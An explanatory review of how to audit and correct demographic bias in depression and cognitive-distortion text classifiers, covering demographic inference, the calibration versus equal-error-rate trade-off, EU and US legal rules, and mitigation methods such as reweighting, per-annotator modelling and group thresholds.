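Most datasets do not record which group a writer belongs to. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) mentions legal barriers to collecting such data and privacy limits on sharing it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains, for example, that American car-loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not require applicants to state their race.

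Asking people directly gives the best labels. It also lets them consent to the audit and describe themselves in their own terms. The main drawback is that many people refuse. When Rutter and colleagues asked people for their Twitter usernames, only 40% gave one. If the people a classifier serves worst are also the most likely to refuse, the audit will overstate the classifier's performance.

Researchers can also link texts to survey answers or official records. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) combined North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, with car-insurance prices by postal area. This kind of link needs a name or an address, which Reddit accounts usually lack. With consent, a clinic could link patients' messages to questionnaires and demographic details already in their records.

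The remaining option is to infer the group. The standard American method for race combines a surname with a place of residence:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and 3 in every 10,000 Black people and 1 in every 10,000 White people live in a certain area. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% probability of being Black. Researchers seldom know where a social-media user lives, so they infer race and gender from usernames or posts.

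Errors in this inference can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a depression classifier misses 20% of 900 depressed White users and 40% of 100 depressed Black users, and a program infers race correctly for 80% of each group. The program labels 260 users as Black, but only 80 of them are. The miss rate among those 260 is (80 × 40% + 180 × 20%) / 260, or 26%, compared with 21% among those labelled White. The measured gap is therefore about 6 points, although the true gap is 20. Xin and colleagues show that misclassification pulls the measured results of smaller groups towards those of the majority, even when the program is right about most people. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) adds that many methods are least accurate for the smallest groups.

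The program's errors can also create a gap if the people it puts in the wrong group are unusually easy or hard for the classifier. In this invented example, the program assigns everyone who writes in slang to group B and everyone else to group A.

| Depressed users | Group A | Group B | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in slang | 20, of whom 12 missed | 80, of whom 24 missed | 36 of 100 |
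| Do not write in slang | 80, of whom 16 missed | 20, of whom 4 missed | 20 of 100 |
| Missed in total | 28 of 100 | 28 of 100 | |

Suppose an audit uses a program to infer whether each person belongs to group A or B, and the program is right about 80% of people. If the classifier misses 28% of cases in each group, the audit could still report that it misses 20% in A and 36% in B. Chen and colleagues construct a similar case in lending, where a true difference of 10 percentage points in approval rates appears as 46. Audits of text classifiers seem especially vulnerable to this error, because the same words can influence both the inferred group and the diagnosis. Aguirre and colleagues tried splitting each user's tweets between the two tasks, but this may not help much, because someone who writes slang in one half will probably write it in the other.

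Chen and colleagues found that the error in the measured gap also depended strongly on the cut-off, meaning how certain the program had to be before it assigned someone to a group. They propose instead counting a person with a 70% probability of belonging to a group as 0.7 of a member. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it tended to understate the gap.

A better check is to ask a random sample of the writers which group they belong to and compare their answers with the program's labels. The auditor should do this separately for missed and detected cases, because the danger is labeling errors that differ between the two. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine details that every such audit should disclose, because the way group labels go missing can change both the size of the measured gap and the remedy the auditor recommends.

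Inferring race or gender also raises a problem of consent, because it adds a guess to a file that already suggests a mental illness, possibly without the person's knowledge. Aguirre and colleagues recognised that someone could use this combination to target individuals, and they analysed data without identifying details. However, they had to re-identify some users to infer race from their names. The dataset's creators gave permission, but a person who tweeted about a diagnosis in 2012 may never have expected to be re-identified.

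### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A classifier that gives probabilities rather than a yes or no is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% probability of depression are depressed. To check this, auditors sort the people in each group into bins by predicted probability, then compare the average prediction in each bin with the share who are depressed. The expected calibration error is the average difference across bins, with bins that hold more people counting for more. It depends partly on the bin boundaries, so Roy and colleagues calculate it with bins of equal width and again with bins holding equal numbers of people.

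In general, a classifier cannot be calibrated in every group and also meet equalised odds. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal prevalence or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for true cases, and the same average score across groups for non-cases.

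The proof is short. Let p be a group's prevalence, x the average score of its cases and y the average score of its non-cases. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of cases, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

which gives

y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p)

Suppose cases score 0.6 on average in both groups. Non-cases must then average 0.07 in a group with a prevalence of 15%, and 0.02 in a group with a prevalence of 5%. When cases have the same average score in both groups, non-cases can also have the same average only if the classifier gives every case a score of 1 and every non-case a score of 0. The conflict arises only when prevalence differs between groups. Rare cases alone do not cause it, although Roy and colleagues describe it as a result of class imbalance.

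Something similar happens with yes-or-no flags. In an earlier example, a classifier had 80% sensitivity and specificity. Of the people it flagged, 41% had depression in a group with 15% prevalence, compared with 17% in a group with 5% prevalence. To reach 41% in the second group while still finding 80% of cases, the classifier would need a false positive rate of 6% there, compared with 20% in the first group. Flags would then be equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people without depression would be more than three times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

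Which of the theorem's conditions to give up depends on how the classifier is used. For predicting sepsis and hospital readmission, Roy and colleagues prioritize equal miss rates, because a missed patient goes without treatment or support. The same reasoning applies to depression triage. If a therapist reads the predicted probability, calibration matters more, since "30%" should mean the same for every patient. Auditors should measure both, but first check that the difference in prevalence is real. If it comes from a questionnaire that inflates one group's scores, better labels may remove much of the conflict between the two conditions.

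### Testing in the intended setting

The final test uses text from the place where the classifier will work. The Birmingham clinic could run the classifier on consenting patients' messages before any therapist sees its output. The clinic should set the threshold beforehand and have clinicians assess a random sample of all these patients, including those the classifier did not flag, since any cases it missed will be among them.

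Finding missed cases this way requires many assessments. If one person in ten is a case, the 80% classifier leaves 740 of every 1,000 people unflagged, and only 20 of those 740 are cases. A clinic can save work by assessing everyone who was flagged and a random half of the others, counting each person in that half twice. But it would then find only about ten missed cases per 1,000 people, so its estimate of the miss rate would be less certain.

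An audit that finds no problems can also mislead. Roy and colleagues tested their audit on artificial data for 16 conditions, including depression, in which they knew the cause of every disparity. Their method for tracing that cause was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong columns to examine, it missed all 48 disparities that came from the model, and nothing in its output indicated the failure. They also tested an alarm for disparities that develop after a classifier goes into use. Whether the alarm worked depended much more on the simulated group of patients than on the disease, so a clinic can't safely reuse another clinic's alarm threshold.

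### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use suitable data and to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. According to the leasing-industry federation Leaseurope, the start date has been deferred to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

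Whether a distortion classifier counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. A medical device that needs approval from an outside body generally does, while a journaling app that makes no medical claims may not.

An audit by ethnicity needs data that EU law specially protects. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, moved the permission to use this data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias. The makers of a journaling app could therefore audit it by ethnicity even if it is not high-risk. The permission is also meant to be available before the main duties begin, so that companies can prepare.

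The organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias. This is easier to argue now that Keough has shown how simulated patients can lose real differences between groups. The organisation must secure the data, control and document access, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so a later audit may require collecting them again. No other party may receive or access the data. This seems to rule out sending them to an independent auditor, although the auditor could still supply code for the organisation to run.

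In the United States, the main rule is section 92.210 of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), in the version current in mid-July 2026. It bars health programmes that receive money from the federal health department from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, so it would include a classifier that helps a clinic decide whom to see first. The rule would probably not cover a self-help app with no federal funding and no link to a clinic.

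Since May 2025, these programmes have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables measuring race, sex or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty is poorly suited to text classifiers. A depression classifier that takes only a patient's words has no race variable, even if it makes more errors on messages in African American English. The general ban still applies to it, but a clinic that searched only for tools with a race variable would overlook it. Privacy + Security Academy's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools Including AI* (2024) notes that the rule does not specify how to identify or reduce the risk. The rule therefore sets no minimum sample size or limit on the gap between groups.

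## What corrects the bias, and at what cost?

When an audit finds that a classifier misses more cases in one group than in another, its developers can change the data, the labels, the training method or how a clinic uses the results. Which change helps depends on the cause of the gap, and most of them cost money, reduce accuracy or cause more false alarms.

### Changing who is in the data

If a group is missing from the data, the most direct remedy is to recruit people from it. As with data donation, each person can give consent and complete a PHQ-9, but recruiting them takes much more work than a phrase search. If one person in ten is depressed and 40% of those invited agree to share their posts, researchers must invite about 7,500 people to find 300 depressed people from a single group.

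Balanced recruitment doesn't guarantee that models work equally well for every group. Rai and colleagues studied equal numbers of Black and White Facebook users, yet their models predicted depression much less well for the Black users. Recruitment also can't reveal distress that people keep out of their posts.

Some evidence suggests that gaps between groups shrink as datasets grow. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on health and lifestyle data, rather than text, from four populations. In a study of 911 young Americans, the classifier's detection rate was 41 percentage points higher for depressed women than for depressed men. The gap was 17 points in an American survey of 36,259 people and 11 points in a British study of 461,033. Dang and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to larger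 samples and a wider range of risk factors, although the studies also differed in their participants' ages and in how they measured depression.

Cohort sampling means choosing people before knowing whether they are ill. In *Mental Health Surveillance over Social Media with Digital Cohorts*, Amir, Dredze and Ayers (2019) drew a random sample of Twitter users, used programs to infer their age, gender, race and location, and kept 48,000 in the United States. A depression classifier flagged 30.2% of them, compared with an official rate of 6.7%. If the official rate were right for this cohort, at most 22% of the flags would be correct. Some of the excess may be mild depression, which the official figure leaves out.

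The random sample did not select people by what they disclosed, but the classifier was trained on a disclosure dataset of 327 people who had announced a depression diagnosis and 327 controls. It flagged Black and Hispanic users more often than White users, whereas official figures show the opposite. Amir and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have been oversensitive to unfamiliar dialects, but also that official figures may miss illness in groups with less access to care. Their program for inferring race had an F1 of only 0.41, which further weakens the comparison. Aguirre and colleagues recommend trying cohort sampling for new training datasets, which would mean giving the cohort a questionnaire instead of relying on an old classifier.

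### Counting some people more than others

If a group is present but too small, researchers can give its members more weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the dataset

Suppose a dataset has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, while the target population is 60% A and 40% B. Each person from A gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67, and each person from B gets 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. The proportions are now right, but the results depend heavily on 100 people. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

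(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4²) ≈ 500

The 1,000 weighted people provide about as much information as a random sample of 500 from the target population. Weighting also amplifies chance patterns in the small group during training. If one depressed person in group B is a boy-band fan, the classifier is trained as if there were four.

Weighting can't represent a group that is absent from the data. The training portion of CLPsych has no Hispanic men, so their weight would be their population share divided by zero. Researchers could give Hispanic women or White men extra weight instead, but this assumes that Hispanic men write about depression as the substitute group does, which researchers can't check with this dataset. Weighting also can't add missing kinds of people within a group. If all the depressed people from group B in a dataset had announced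 a diagnosis, counting each of them four times would still leave out those who hadn't. Researchers could fill such gaps with synthetic text, but it would be a language model's imitation of how the missing people write.

A related method, reweighing, removes the link between group and label. In the earlier example of unequal disclosure, 62% of the people from group A had the label "depressed", compared with 29% of those from group B, so a classifier could use group A's slang as a sign of depression. Reweighing gives each person the weight

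share with this label in the whole dataset / share with this label in the person's group

Half of the people in that dataset are depressed, so a depressed person from B gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.29, or about 1.75, and one from A gets about 0.81. After weighting, depressed people make up half of each group, and the slang no longer helps predict depression. Weighting keeps everyone in the dataset, whereas balancing the groups in the Twitter data lowered the scores of three of the four.

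In the American survey, reweighing reduced the gap between income groups in the share of cases found from 25 to 9 percentage points. But the method relies on correct labels, so it does not correct for cases mislabeled as controls.

### Changing the labels

Replacing a poor label can remove bias that weighting would not. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* describes programs that recommend patients for preventive care. When trained to predict healthcare costs, the programs gave White patients higher risk scores than African American patients. Training them to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead reduced this bias. For a depression classifier, the equivalent would be replacing announced diagnoses with PHQ-9 scores or clinical interviews.

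Distortion datasets have no such substitute and depend on better annotation. Adding more annotators of the same kind may not be enough. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million posts whose writers had tagged their own mood, and found that emotion classifiers misread men's posts more often than women's. To see whether people make the same mistake, the researchers used a dataset in which writers described an event that had made them feel a given emotion. Five annotators read each description with the emotion word removed and guessed the emotion.

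| | Men's descriptions | Women's descriptions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, individual annotators | 27.8% | 23.6% | 4.2 points |
| Wrong, majority of five | 23.4% | 18.2% | 5.2 points |

Voting reduced errors for both groups but did not close the gap between them, because it cannot correct a misunderstanding that most annotators share. The difference after voting is only just statistically significant, and the study concerns emotions rather than distortions. Still, the result is a reason to recruit annotators who are familiar with the writers' lives instead of simply recruiting more annotators.

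*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled aggression differently from graduate students. Even if one in three annotators comes from the community concerned, a majority vote can overrule them every time. No study appears to have measured how much such annotators would improve distortion labels.

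More context could help annotators, as it helped Lybarger and colleagues' classifier. Earlier messages might show whether a family had criticised the writer. A project that collects new text could also ask each writer, "What makes you think so?" Gathering this context takes time and reveals more private information, and an annotator who doubts every report of racism may also doubt the writer's answer.

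### Keeping the disagreement

A model can learn to predict each annotator's label instead of a single combined label. In the model by Davani and colleagues, a shared part turns the text into numbers, and each annotator has a separate output layer that learns only from the texts that person labelled. A vote among the predicted labels gives the final label.

On 27,665 posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, this raised F1 from 0.573 to 0.595 and added about two minutes to a 20-minute training run. Precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59, but recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60. That trade-off might suit a moderator dealing with too many false alarms, but probably not a service looking for people in distress.

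When a model has a separate output layer for each annotator, those who label only a few texts provide too little data to train theirs well. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, therefore grouped annotators who tended to agree, usually into three clusters, and modelled each cluster. They tested this on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. With the best method for each task, average F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.49 for emotion and from 0.61 to 0.74 for hate speech. Part of the hate-speech gain may be accidental, because the majority-vote model scored only 0.21 on Zulu posts, while every clustered model scored about 0.83 or more. The 0.21 looks like the result of a failed training run.

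The main scores in both studies compare the final answer with the majority label. They show that minority labels contain useful information, but they do not show that the models serve people with minority views any better.

A simpler approach is to train on the share of annotators who chose each label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where people genuinely disagree, this distribution is the correct target. But the distribution depends on who the annotators are. Suppose four of five annotators label "The guard thinks I'm here to steal" as mind reading, and the fifth, who has often been followed around shops, does not. A majority vote gives the classifier a target of 1 and the share gives 0.8, so either way it learns that the thought is probably distorted. If none of the five had that experience, they would all choose mind reading and the share would also be 1.

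TherapistQA is poorly suited to these methods because most of its questions have only one annotator. Sharma and colleagues did record uncertainty in their GPT-4 labels, but it reflects one model's inconsistency across five runs rather than disagreement between people. If no label was stable across the runs, they labeled the question "not sure if distortion" when at least one run had found no distortion, and "not sure which distortion" otherwise.

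### Changing what the model learns

Ordinary training minimises the average error over everyone, so a small group's errors have little influence. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* tested two alternatives on DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews with people who had also completed the PHQ-8. Worst-group training minimises the error, or loss L, of whichever group currently has the highest:

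L = max(L₁, L₂, …)

A fairness penalty instead adds the largest difference between any two groups to the usual loss:

L = L(usual) + λ × max |Lᵢ − Lⱼ|

A larger λ emphasizes equality more. The researchers applied both methods to MentalRoBERTa, a language model adapted to mental-health text. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of depressed people identified, and the second is the share of other people wrongly flagged, which can be derived from the published balanced accuracy.

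| Training | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% / 4% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 20% |
| Worst-group | 74% / 29% | 88% / 31% | 63% / 33% |
| Fairness penalty | 98% / 85% | 100% / 84% | 98% / 84% |

The penalty almost closed the racial gap, but it did so by flagging nearly everyone. Worst-group training did better. It found many more depressed African American participants but also raised many more false alarms, and their balanced accuracy rose only from 0.71 to 0.72. For White participants, it missed more cases and raised more false alarms. The results for Hispanic participants are unreliable because only three of them had depression.

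The share of cases found differed by 14 percentage points between women and men. Worst-group training narrowed this gap to 8 points, and balanced accuracy rose slightly for both groups. The penalty narrowed the gap to 4 points, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.59 for women and from 0.67 to 0.56 for men.

The new loss functions may not account for all the extra cases found. When correcting for gender, the researchers had also cut the data to 19 people in each combination of gender and depression, so half were depressed. A classifier trained on such data will flag more people whatever its loss function. The published precision figures suggest that they also tested the corrected models on a sample with a higher proportion of depressed people than the original.

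The same study tried to correct GPT-4o-mini's bias with a prompt that listed signs of depression and told the model to treat people equally regardless of gender or race. When the prompt included one worked example, these instructions reduced the gap between women and men in cases found from 7 points to 3, and balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.02. The study describes the original gap as significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. With one example, the gap between African American and White participants stayed at 26 points. With five, the instructions reduced it from 20 points to 14, but balanced accuracy for African American participants fell from 0.81 to 0.74.

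A fairness term can also produce a useless classifier with a perfect fairness score. In *FAIR_XAI*, Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) combined transcripts with voice and facial measurements from a larger version of the same interview collection. They penalised their models for relying on features closely linked to gender, and every model trained this way labelled everyone "not depressed". The gap between women and men was zero, and accuracy was 70% because 70% of the test participants were not depressed.

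Their fairness prompts had mixed results. With the prompt, one model found 14 of 17 depressed people instead of 10, but its false alarms rose from 4 to 15, and the gender gap in cases found grew slightly. Another model had "perfect equal opportunity" with and without the prompt, because it flagged almost everyone. Chiang and colleagues advise rejecting any fairness gain that comes with a collapse in prediction.

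Neither these methods nor the Dutch project's method for disguising a text's origin can add information that is missing from the text. If a depressed person writes only about football, changing the loss function gives the classifier no new evidence.

### A different threshold for each group

Developers can also change the score threshold at which a model flags someone, without retraining the model. Dang and colleagues propose lowering the threshold for groups whose cases the model misses more often, until it detects the same share of their cases as it does across the whole training population. The other groups keep the usual threshold.

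Suppose group B has 100 depressed people and 900 others. At the usual threshold, a classifier finds 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900. With a lower threshold, it might find 80 and wrongly flag 180. A clinic that calls everyone flagged would then reach 20 more people who need help and make 90 more unnecessary calls.

Dang and colleagues compared this method with four others in 32 combinations of dataset, model and personal attribute. Separate thresholds did best in 18 and reweighing in 12. They ranked the methods by a combined score that weighted accuracy more than fairness, and the winning method was their own. Deleting the attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, never did best, probably because other variables carry much of the same information. Deletion is even less promising for text classifiers, which usually have no such variable to delete.

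Correcting for one attribute often made the results less equal for another. In the smallest dataset, every method that narrowed the gap between the sexes also reduced accuracy considerably. Dang and colleagues also warn that a good threshold is hard to find for a small group. With only 30 cases from that group, a few unusual people can move the threshold a long way.

The clinical objection to separate thresholds is that two patients with the same score may get different treatment because of their race or sex. A therapist would have trouble explaining this to the patient who was not flagged. One answer is that the same score may not indicate the same risk in both groups, but the developer needs good data from each group to show that. The clinic also has to decide what to do with patients who belong to several groups or decline to state one.

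Separate thresholds also raise legal difficulties. Under the American rule on patient care decision support tools, a threshold that depends on race or sex might itself count as discrimination. In the European Union, Article 4a requires organisations to delete ethnicity data once they have corrected the bias, but using separate thresholds for ethnic groups requires each new patient's ethnicity for as long as the tool is in use. Reweighing requires this information only during training, which makes it easier to defend.

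Dang and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for the groups the classifier serves worst when it is used in primary care, where a missed case may go untreated and a doctor can correct a false alarm. In specialist care, where false alarms use up scarce appointments, they prefer methods such as reweighing that can also reduce false alarms.

### Leaving decisions to people

A classifier can leave uncertain cases to people. With the model that has one output per annotator, uncertainty can be measured by how much the outputs disagree. If a share p of them are yes, the uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. In the hate-speech test, the uncertainty averaged 0.049 for correct answers and 0.170 for wrong ones. A clinic could, for example, send the uncertain messages to a therapist and use the classifier to sort the rest.

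Abstaining catches only the errors the model is unsure about. Davani and colleagues found some errors where the model had little or no uncertainty, and a mistake that all the annotators shared would probably be among them. Abstaining can also create a new inequality. If the model is unsure about 30% of group B's messages but only 10% of group A's, people in group B will wait for a human reader three times as often.

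*The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026) calls for clinician oversight, informed consent and careful risk management for any use of a distress detector built on social-media text. Oversight works best when the clinician can ask the patient what happened, and less well when she trusts the program's fluent explanation over her own judgement, a danger that Chiang and colleagues raise. She also needs to read some of the unflagged messages, since any missed cases are among them.

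The most cautious option is to use a classifier only for groups in which an audit has shown that it works. A clinic could use it for English-speaking adults and have staff read messages from teenagers. This prevents errors from untested use, but it doesn't make the classifier work for the excluded groups, which may already have the least access to care. If the clinic has no staff to read their messages, the restriction leaves them without the service.

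### Is levelling down an improvement?

Some corrections narrow a gap mainly by making results worse for the better-served group. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) includes an example from recorded speech. Training on a smaller, balanced sample reduced the difference in F1 between women and men from 0.062 to 0.008. Almost nine-tenths of that reduction came from a drop in women's score, from 0.644 to 0.597, while men's rose only from 0.582 to 0.589.

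Such a change is hard to call an improvement if men gain nothing. Suppose a forum's classifier misses 30 of 100 young people in distress in group A and 70 of 100 in group B. A new version that misses 70 in each group has equal miss rates, but it leaves 40 more people in group A without an answer and helps nobody in group B. Dang and colleagues similarly argue that most people would not consider it fair to reduce inequality in depression screening by finding fewer true cases overall.

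The judgement changes when the groups compete for a limited resource. If a clinic has 100 urgent appointments and the classifier gives 70 to depressed people in group A and 30 to equally ill people in group B, an even split takes 20 appointments from group A and gives them to 20 more people in group B.

Many real cases lie between these two. In the interview study, worst-group training found 28 more of every 100 depressed African American participants and 8 fewer of every 100 depressed White participants. In a clinic with 100 depressed Black patients and 900 depressed White patients, the same changes would mean finding 28 more Black patients and about 70 fewer White patients. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off group might accept that, but someone who counts every missed patient equally would not. A developer can often avoid the choice by lowering the threshold only for Black patients,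 but then has to answer the objections to separate thresholds, and Black patients receive the extra false alarms.
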